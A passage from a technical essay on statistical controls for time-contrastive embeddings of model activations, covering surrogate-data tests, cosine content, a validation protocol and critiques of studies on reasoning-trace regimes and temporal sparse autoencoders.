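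Shuffling is still a good test for memorising. If an encoder trained at Δ = 1 maps shuffled vectors to a smooth curve, it could do the same for any sequence. A milder test shuffles blocks of the sequence and keeps the order within each block. Even a random walk would differ from its block-shuffled copies, because the copies jump wherever two blocks meet.

**AR(1) copies.** Climate researchers have long used a stricter comparison. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith test for irregular oscillations against coloured noise, in which neighbouring values are correlated. For activations, one can apply PCA, simulate an independent AR(1) process for each component with the same variance and one-step autocorrelation, and rotate the result back. The copies have the same covariance between activations as the real data, apart from sampling error.

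Real data can beat these copies simply because it has more than one time scale. Suppose half of a component's variance comes from a slow process with ρ = 0.99 and half from a fast one with ρ = 0.9. Its one-step autocorrelation is 0.945. At a lag of 100, a copy matched to that value has an autocorrelation of 0.003, while the component has 0.18.

Another approach is to remove the autocorrelation before making the plot. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) does this for genetic maps by combining PCA with a model of spatial correlation. For activations, one could predict each vector from the one before and embed only the prediction errors. This is risky if the structure of interest changes slowly, because subtracting the prediction removes most of it. For a component with ρ = 0.99, the errors have 14% of the component's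 standard deviation.

If the variance of a sequence keeps growing, a random walk is a better null model. The simplest way to make a random-walk copy is to multiply each step between consecutive vectors by +1 or −1 at random, then add the steps up again. The copy moves as far as the real trajectory at every token, but each step is as likely to reverse the previous one as to continue it. A random walk is the wrong null model for a sequence that keeps returning to its mean, because the copy's variance keeps growing. For example, an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 and variance 1 has a mean squared step of 0.2, so its random-walk copy would have a variance of 2,000 after 10,000 steps.

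**Phase-randomised copies.** These match the autocorrelation at every lag. A Fourier transform writes the sequence as a sum of waves, each with a size and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. The copy keeps the sizes and shifts the phases at random:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f X(f)\,e^{i\varphi_f}\,e^{2\pi i f t/n},\qquad \varphi_{-f} = -\varphi_f.$$

X(f) is the vector of Fourier coefficients at frequency f, and the second condition keeps the copy real-valued. Adding the same random phase φ to every activation at a given frequency preserves all the lagged covariances between activations, provided that lags wrap round from the end of the sequence to the start.

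PCA and tICA use only these covariances, so they return the same eigenvalues for the copy as for the real data. This means that even a meaningful linear result can't pass this test. Only a nonlinear encoder can find a difference, and that difference may be due to distinct states or just to statistics that change through the text.

Phase randomisation gives a false positive when a sequence ends far from where it began. The Fourier transform treats the sequence as a loop, so the gap between the last vector and the first counts as a sudden jump. In a random walk, the first principal component is half a cycle of a cosine. A wave that completes one full cycle over the sequence holds only 72% of that component's variance and faster waves hold the rest, so randomising their phases makes the curve jagged. The real plot would then look smoother than its randomised copies, even though a random walk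 has no structure beyond its autocorrelation.

*Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* reduces this problem by choosing segments whose two ends match. This won't work for a random walk in thousands of dimensions, because it never returns near an earlier position. Randomising the phases of the steps and then summing the randomised steps does work, but the copy still ends where the original did, so it can't test for a steady drift from start to end.

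A variant called IAAFT also preserves the distribution of each variable's values. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* shuffles the values, then alternately restores the wave sizes and the values for up to 500 rounds. The researchers made 50 copies of each point's signal this way and combined them into 500 artificial data sets to decide how many components of the real data to keep. Because the researchers treated each point separately, the copies also lost the correlations between points, so the real data could score higher than the copies because of those correlations alone.

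IAAFT copies also match the original's distribution of values, which can hide structure. The two-state sequence with autocorrelation 0.9^Δ takes only two values, and so does its IAAFT copy, so both embed as two points. A plain phase-randomised copy takes a continuous range of values and embeds as a curve, so it is the better choice when looking for distinct states.

Holding out single tokens at random is nearly useless, because each one has close neighbours in the training data. Holding out a continuous block, with a gap of about three correlation times before it, is much better. A low loss on the block rules out memorising, but it doesn't show that the structure is real, because the loss will also be low for any AR(1) process that the encoder has learned to follow.

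**Sweeps over Δ.** If the encoder has found an eigenfunction of a reversible Markov process, the time scale −Δ/ln r should be the same at every offset, where r is the output's autocorrelation at lag Δ. For the first free response it is about

$$\frac{2T^2}{\pi^2\Delta},$$

which for 10,000 tokens is 2 million steps at Δ = 10 and 200,000 at Δ = 100. A time scale that is longer than the text and falls in proportion to 1/Δ is a clear sign that the encoder is tracking elapsed time. The look of the curve is a poor guide here, since an encoder that can produce the free responses may draw the same arc at several offsets.

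iTuna's guide to CEBRA explains that two models can differ by an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) and still be equally correct, so researchers must align the models' trajectories before comparing them. But if separate encoders each memorise a text at Δ = 1 and the texts have the same length, the aligned trajectories will agree almost perfectly even if the texts are unrelated.

A better approach is to train one encoder on some texts and apply it, unchanged, to others. Comparing moments with similar content at different positions, such as a change of subject at token 200 in one text and token 600 in another, can rule out a position signal that all the texts share.

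### Measuring how much of the plot is time

Researchers who simulate proteins have a number for how closely a component follows the cosine expected from a random walk. The definition in GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, a manual page for a widely used simulation program, is

$$c_i = \frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^T \cos(i\pi t/T)\,p_i(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^T p_i(t)^2\,dt},$$

where pᵢ(t) is the i-th principal component over time. This is the cosine content, and it runs from 0 to 1.

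It needs a small change for time-contrastive embeddings, because their axes can rotate. An equal mixture of the first two cosines would score only 0.5 against either one. The alternative is to compare the whole embedding with the first K free responses, y₁ to y_K:

$$S_K = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t y_k(t)\,(z_t-\bar z)\right\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\|z_t-\bar z\|^2}.$$

Here z_t is the embedded point at time t and z̄ is the average point. S_K is the share of the embedding's variance that the first K cosines explain. Rotating the plot doesn't change S_K. The table gives the expected value of S_3 in some simple cases.

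| Output of the encoder | Share explained by the first three cosines |
|---|---|
| Slowest function of a rat's position over 100 steady crossings | 0% |
| White noise, 10,000 samples | 0.03% |
| AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99, 10,000 samples | 6% |
| One coordinate of a random walk | 83% |
| Two states, with a single switch halfway | 90% |
| Steady movement in a straight line | 99.8% |

A low share is good evidence that the plot shows more than elapsed time. A high share is harder to interpret, since steady progress and a real switch both score above a random walk. Protein researchers also disagree about what a high share means. According to the GROMACS manual, values close to 1 for the first few components mean that the largest movements come from random diffusion. A course page from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry says that the direction of the movement may still be meaningful,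 and that the simulation hasn't run long enough to settle.

Wassenaar (2015), in *Cosine content of an eigenvector in PCA after 100ns still 0.9*, gives what seems to me the best reading of a high cosine content, which is that the molecule moved mostly one way during the simulation. It may have changed shape, but nobody has seen it change back, so we can't tell whether this was a one-time event. A text with one beginning and one end has the same problem. It helps to add more texts rather than analyze the same one more finely.

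On the unit sphere, the curve bends, and describing it takes higher-frequency cosines, so three cosines may be too few. The choice of K matters less if the researcher uses the same K for the real data and the artificial copies.

### Choosing settings by how the plot looks

CEBRA's usage guide advises users to vary the settings and look for clear structure in the plot during the first stage of an analysis, which uses time alone. In the next stage, which uses labels, the guide compares losses and recommends a proper validation split. It also warns that an embedding will collapse if the labels have no counterpart in the data. These later checks are sound, but researchers who embed activations without labels can't go beyond the first stage.

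Choosing the clearest plot then favours settings that can produce curves from any data, such as a wide input window or a large encoder trained for a long time. The guide suggests training longer if the embedding looks like a cloud, and adding hidden units and output dimensions if repeated runs disagree. Both are reasonable if the model is undertrained, but if the data has no structure, a cloud and disagreement between runs are correct results, and following the advice can replace them with a clean, repeatable curve.

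CEBRA's default of 32 hidden units limits this for neural recordings. With 41 neurons, the first layer of the default encoder has about 1,300 weights. With 4,000 activations it has 128,000, far more than the number of tokens in most texts.

The chance of finding structure by accident also grows with the number of plots tried. Five encoders, four offsets and three output sizes make 60 plots. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking structured by accident, the chance of at least one doing so would be 95%. The true figure is lower because the runs share their data, and it can be estimated by repeating the same search on artificial copies and picking the clearest plot from each.

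### A protocol for one data set

Suppose a researcher has 4,000 activations per token from one layer of a model, over 40 texts of 2,000 tokens each. A full test could go as follows.

1. Split the texts before plotting anything. Use 20 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 10 for the final test.
2. Compute PCA on the training texts and keep 50 components. With 40,000 training tokens, a linear encoder can then extract an autocorrelation of only about 0.05 from white noise.
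3. Plot the autocorrelation of each component and use it to choose a few offsets, such as 5, 25 and 100. Use an encoder that reads one token at a time, and draw negatives from the same text so that the identity of the text can't lower the loss.
4. Make 99 phase-randomised copies of the data set and 99 AR(1) copies, treating each text separately. If the texts drift, randomise the phases of the steps.
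5. Repeat the whole procedure on every copy, including PCA, training and the choice of offset. Passing the copies through the encoder trained on the real data would be unfair, because that encoder is tuned to the real data.
6. On the test texts, compare the loss and the cosine share with those of the copies. If the real loss is lower than all 99 losses from one kind of copy, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100.
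7. Add a known pattern, such as switching between two states, to some of the copies and check that the procedure detects it. Otherwise a negative result may only mean that the test is too weak.
8. Ask someone who hasn't seen the embedding to mark events in the test texts, such as changes of subject. Check whether the embedding predicts these marks better than embeddings of the copies do.

Training on the real data and the 198 copies at three offsets takes 597 runs, or about 20 hours at two minutes each. The copies with added patterns require additional runs.

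The copies are essential in the last step because slowly varying sequences often correlate by chance. Over 2,000 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated AR(1) processes with ρ = 0.99 has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for independent samples. A correlation of 0.4 with the marked events would therefore not be unusual.

The last step can also reveal real structure in a result that failed the sixth, because one cause of the autocorrelation may be what the researcher is looking for. For example, if the model's activations encode the topic of the text linearly and the topic drifts slowly, the loss on the phase-randomised copies may match the loss on the real data. The marks can still show that the curve follows the topic.

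### Do the turning points carry information?

A participant in an online discussion of random walks and PCA argued that people shouldn't dismiss a curve just because it has the expected shape. In their view, if a process develops in stages, the first component tracks its progress through them. The second component then reverses direction near the midpoint of that progress, which may be far from the middle of the recording. The participant had seen this in several systems but had only a partial proof.

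A simple case supports the argument. Suppose a trajectory visits three states that last for 10%, 10% and 80% of a text, and the two moves between them are equally long and at right angles. PCA then puts the turn in the second state, between 10% and 20% of the way through the text.

But a random walk with uneven speed also moves the turn, even though it has no stages. If v(t) is the mean squared step length at time t, the components f(t) of a high-dimensional walk satisfy

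$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{f'(t)}{v(t)}\right) = -\frac{f(t)}{\lambda},\qquad f'(0)=f'(T)=0,$$

which describes a vibrating string whose density varies along its length. For steps twice as long in the first half of the text as in the second, the solution puts the turn 36% of the way through. The walk has completed half of its total squared movement after 31% of the text, so the turn has shifted most of the way from the middle to that point.

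The turn therefore mainly indicates when the trajectory moved most. Random-walk copies with flipped signs keep the length of every step, so their turn is in the same place in both examples. A plot of how far the activations move, averaged over enough tokens to suppress noise, would show this without an embedding.

The argument is weaker for time-contrastive plots than for PCA. The free responses turn at the middle token whatever the text contains, and the turn disappears on the unit sphere. To test whether a turn depends on content, a researcher could collect texts whose subject changes at different points, from 20% to 80% of the way through, and check whether the turn follows the change more closely than it does in the sign-flipped copies.

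## What have such embeddings shown about language models?

A language model's activations are strongly autocorrelated before anyone embeds them, partly because of attention. Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the text so far, and neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same text.

### Why activations are autocorrelated

Suppose the weights are all equal and the token vectors are independent noise with variance σ². The average at position t is then a random walk divided by t. For an earlier position s, the covariance and correlation of the two averages are

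$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{t},\qquad \mathrm{Corr}(s,t) = \sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}.$$

The correlation is exactly that of a random walk, so even on meaningless text, equal attention weights produce a rescaled random walk.

Untrained models are close to this case. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average dot product between the activations at the last token and those a given number of tokens earlier. In a small untrained model, this average was the same at every lag, which they attribute to nearly uniform attention. This matches the formula σ²/t, which depends only on the later position, here always the last token.

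Training replaces this flat autocorrelation with one that reflects the content. Cagnetta and Acevedo used artificial sentences of 32 tokens, generated by splitting one hidden symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on, so each hidden symbol produces a block of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. After training, the autocorrelation in the fourth layer fell in steps at the lags where these blocks end. Each step appeared during training, when the model learned the corresponding level of the hierarchy.

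The experiments on real text used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. In five open models, deeper layers had more autocorrelation, and their features stayed active for more tokens in a row. Removing one long-lasting feature from a stretch of text lowered the autocorrelation there by 3% to 13%, compared with at most 0.7% for a briefly active feature.

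When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens of each text, some autocorrelation remained. It came from the text's average activation, which contributes the same amount at every lag. A contrastive encoder can use this average to tell texts apart when its negatives come from other texts. Subtracting each text's average removes this component and is an easy precaution before training one encoder on many texts.

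*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B also aren't stationary, because the similarity between tokens 5 to 20 steps apart depends on their position in the text. The activations of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly. It is far from evenly spread, so activations from unrelated text would explain more than 22%, but the overlap with context is still likely to be large.

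*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that features for a concept often activate at scattered positions in a text. A time-contrastive encoder can miss such a concept entirely, because it mainly captures information that changes slowly.

### Regimes in reasoning traces

Harrasse and colleagues asked whether training a model to reason changes how its activations move from sentence to sentence. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning-tuned counterparts on three sets of mathematics problems and one broader set of exam questions. They represented each sentence by the activation vector at its last token and trained a CEBRA-style encoder with an offset of one sentence. The negatives were distant sentences from the same trace or sentences from other traces.

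To the embedded points z they fitted a model that switches between a few linear rules:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t}z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here s is the current regime, one of K. Each regime has its own rule and its own noise, and a table of transition probabilities governs the switches between regimes. K was chosen with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs the fit against the number of parameters.

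Their most consistent finding is that reasoning-tuned models have "more differentiated" transitions. They measured this by the total variation distance between each row of the transition table and a uniform row, where 0 means every regime is equally likely to come next. The table gives their average distances for base and reasoning-tuned models, in that order. The last column is calculated from those two averages.

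| Model pair | Regimes in effective use | Probability of staying, p | Distance from uniform | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

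If a model stays in its regime with probability p and otherwise moves to any of the others with equal chance, the distance is exactly p − 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. This formula matches all eight measured values to within 0.02, so the distance carries almost no information about which regime follows which. The distance rose in Llama because the model stayed in each regime longer, and in the two smaller Qwen models because the number of regimes grew.

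Longer traces could cause both changes. A trace that passes once through five stages remains in the same stage for 56% of its steps if it has 10 sentences and 86% if it has 30. More sentences also provide more evidence for extra regimes under the BIC. Reasoning-tuned models usually write longer solutions, and none of the four controls that Harrasse and colleagues describe matches the traces for length.

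One of those controls does rule out the simpler explanation that the comparison is between right and wrong answers. On problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the average stay was 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning-tuned one. For Qwen-1.5B, the averages were 2.2 and 4.7.

The evidence on whether regimes persist is mixed, though. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 reasoning traces, the number of regimes on one benchmark rose from 2 to 9 within the first quarter of training, but the probability of staying in a regime fell over the course of training.

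### Random pairs and shuffled sentences

Training on adjacent sentences rewards an embedding that changes slowly, so this training could create persistence by itself. To test this, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder with positives drawn from random non-adjacent sentences of the same trace. They then fitted five regimes to the sentences in their true order.

Removing adjacency lowered the average probability of staying, over 12 combinations of model and data set, from about 0.66 to 0.58 for base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 for reasoning-tuned ones. The reasoning-tuned model still had the higher probability in all 12, although the margin was only 0.01 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500. Adjacency therefore explains some of the apparent persistence, but it doesn't create the difference between the models. It raises the probability more for base models, so removing it widens the average gap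 from 0.15 to 0.20.

Training on random pairs still rewards features that stay constant within a trace. Under the spectral loss, a function's eigenvalue for such pairs is roughly the share of its variance between traces. A function that varies only within traces has an eigenvalue of about zero or slightly less, however slowly it varies, so the loss doesn't favor encoders that track slow changes within a trace. Any persistence in those changes must come from the activations, and a continuous encoder passes it on. This control therefore separates the effect of the loss from the autocorrelation of the data, but it can't distinguish autocorrelation from regimes.

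In the other control, Harrasse and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and shuffled the embedded sentences within each trace before fitting the regimes. For the reasoning-tuned Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average stay in a regime fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences. On the two benchmarks they tabulate, the switching model's explained variance in predicting the next point was 0.04 to 0.12 higher than a single linear rule's before shuffling and 0.05 to 0.44 lower after.

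The order of the sentences matters, but shuffling would also remove the persistence of an AR(1) process. With sentences in random order, stays in two equally common regimes would average two sentences, and stays would be shorter if there were more equally common regimes. After shuffling, eight of the twelve average stays were longer than two sentences, and one was 4.6. Many traces must therefore spend most of their sentences in one regime, as they would if the regimes partly reflected which trace a sentence came from.

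Another variant replaced the contrastive encoder with PCA. It still recovered the difference between base and reasoning-tuned models, but it split the traces into more and shorter regimes. So the difference doesn't depend on time-contrastive training, though a loss that rewards embeddings that change slowly would be expected to produce longer regimes.

Harrasse and colleagues prefer CEBRA and derive a criterion for when it should predict better than PCA. The criterion held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning-tuned models and 4 of 16 for base models. But they derived it by comparing upper bounds on the two methods' prediction errors, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

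### Regimes or longer correlation times?

Harrasse and colleagues report no random-walk, AR(1) or other matched control. Their linear autoregressive model is a baseline for prediction, and they didn't use it to generate artificial traces.

This is a serious gap, because a difference in autocorrelation alone could produce their main numbers. Cut an AR(1) process at its mean into a high state and a low state. From one step to the next, it stays on the same side with probability

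$$1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi},$$

which is 0.67 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.81 for ρ = 0.83. These are about the averages for base and reasoning-tuned models. With five states the same probabilities would need higher values of ρ, but neither process has any regimes.

The better fit of several regimes doesn't show that the process follows several rules either. In an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9, the next value of the second eigenfunction, x² − 1, varies more around its expected value when x is far from the mean, with 35 times as much variance at x = 2 as at x = 0. One linear rule with constant noise can't reproduce that, so with enough data the BIC would favour several regimes even though the process follows a single rule. Harrasse and colleagues found that swapping the fitted rules between regimes made predictions much worse, but that would happen with any curve cut into pieces and fitted piece by piece.

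Their test on new data is more useful. An encoder trained on GSM8K and then frozen gave similar transition tables on SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, with similarity scores of at least 0.85, so it hadn't merely memorised its training traces. But these scores are less impressive than they look, because any two four-state tables that give every state a 0.8 probability of staying the same score at least 0.80, even if their transitions between different states are completely different.

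The best evidence that the regimes are meaningful comes from labels made independently of the embedding. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role, such as planning, computing or checking. In the reasoning-tuned Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the expressions of uncertainty and 68% of the self-checks. Such sentences can occur at many points in a solution, so their position is unlikely to explain the match. Another regime contained mostly final answers, but an encoder that tracked only position would separate those too.

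They also intervened in the base models, nudging the activations every 20 tokens towards the regime that the reasoning-tuned model would most probably enter next. On problems that a base model had failed in all eight tries, the nudged model solved between 22% and 60% within eight attempts.

The unsteered score is zero because of how Harrasse and colleagues selected the problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row, but it would still have a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight fresh attempts without any nudge. They report neither fresh unsteered attempts nor nudges of the same size in random directions, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the regimes.

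One practical application scored the first quarter of several solutions, partly by how much time each spent in regimes associated with failure, and continued only the most promising one. This beat a vote among complete solutions in 11 of 12 settings, and by 4.5 percentage points on average over all 12. The regimes evidently help predict success, although a continuous measure of progress might predict it just as well.

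### Neighbouring tokens as pairs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, apply a time-contrastive loss to single tokens. They train a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features and add an InfoNCE loss at Δ = 1 to a fifth of them, using other pairs in a shuffled batch as negatives. The network must also reconstruct its input, which limits how far it can specialise in slow variables. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that it still learns to reproduce the states of individual tokens.

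Their comparison of offsets is the most direct test of the theory on language model activations. They trained a second version on Pythia-160M with positives drawn at random from up to 25 tokens back. Then, using a few features at a time, they tried to predict which exam question a token came from, the question's subject, and the token's part of speech. Compared with Δ = 1, the random offsets raised accuracy by 0.11 for the question, but lowered it by 0.10 for the part of speech and by only 0.02 for the subject.

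The eigenvalues predict this, because a question's identity never changes within a text, while the part of speech changes at almost every token.

Identifying the question from its embeddings is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because any feature that stays constant within a text would be enough to identify it. Identifying the subject is stronger evidence, since two different questions on the same subject never form a positive pair. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the change between neighbours, accuracy at identifying the subject fell by 0.07.

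They also joined four unrelated texts into one sequence, so they knew where the changes were. The most active features mostly switched at the joins, although some carried on into the next text. Their controls were SAEs without the contrastive loss, and they report no control using artificial sequences with matched autocorrelation. The features trained with the contrastive loss were also smoother than those of ordinary SAEs, but the loss trains them to be smooth.

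Other researchers have used the method with the same short offset. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies it to adjacent tokens to study how reinforcement learning changes reasoning models. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends it to video models by pairing nearby image patches. One variant arranges each frame's patches row by row in a single sequence and uses consecutive patches as positive pairs. An offset of one therefore also pairs the last patch of each row with the first patch of the next, which is on the opposite side of the image.

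*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a time scale for each feature instead of using a fixed offset. After training on Pythia, about half of the autoencoder's state at each token came from the previous token, compared with 65% to 70% on Gemma.

### Smooth curves for stories

Lubana and colleagues obtained smooth curves from language models without a contrastive loss. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder. They plotted stories of up to 100 tokens in three dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar points close together. The predicted part traced a smooth curve, while the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders formed a tangle.

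The predicted part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so some of this smoothness comes from the averaging itself. With equal weights, the averages at tokens 50 and 51 would have a correlation of 0.99 even if the tokens were white noise. The learned weights are less even, and measuring how much smoothness they add would require artificial data. Lubana and colleagues used stationary surrogates, made by shuffling tokens or by averaging the similarity at each lag, only for their measurements of dimension and autocorrelation.

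They also tested whether the predicted part follows the events in a story. In 50 generated stories with labelled events, tokens from the same event were much more similar to each other than tokens from different events. Autocorrelation alone would give such a result, because tokens in the same event are also closer together. For example, in a story of 150 tokens with five equal events, an AR(1) process that is independent of the events and has a correlation time of 30 tokens gives an average correlation of 0.74 within events and 0.22 between them. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within one event and some on either side of a boundary.
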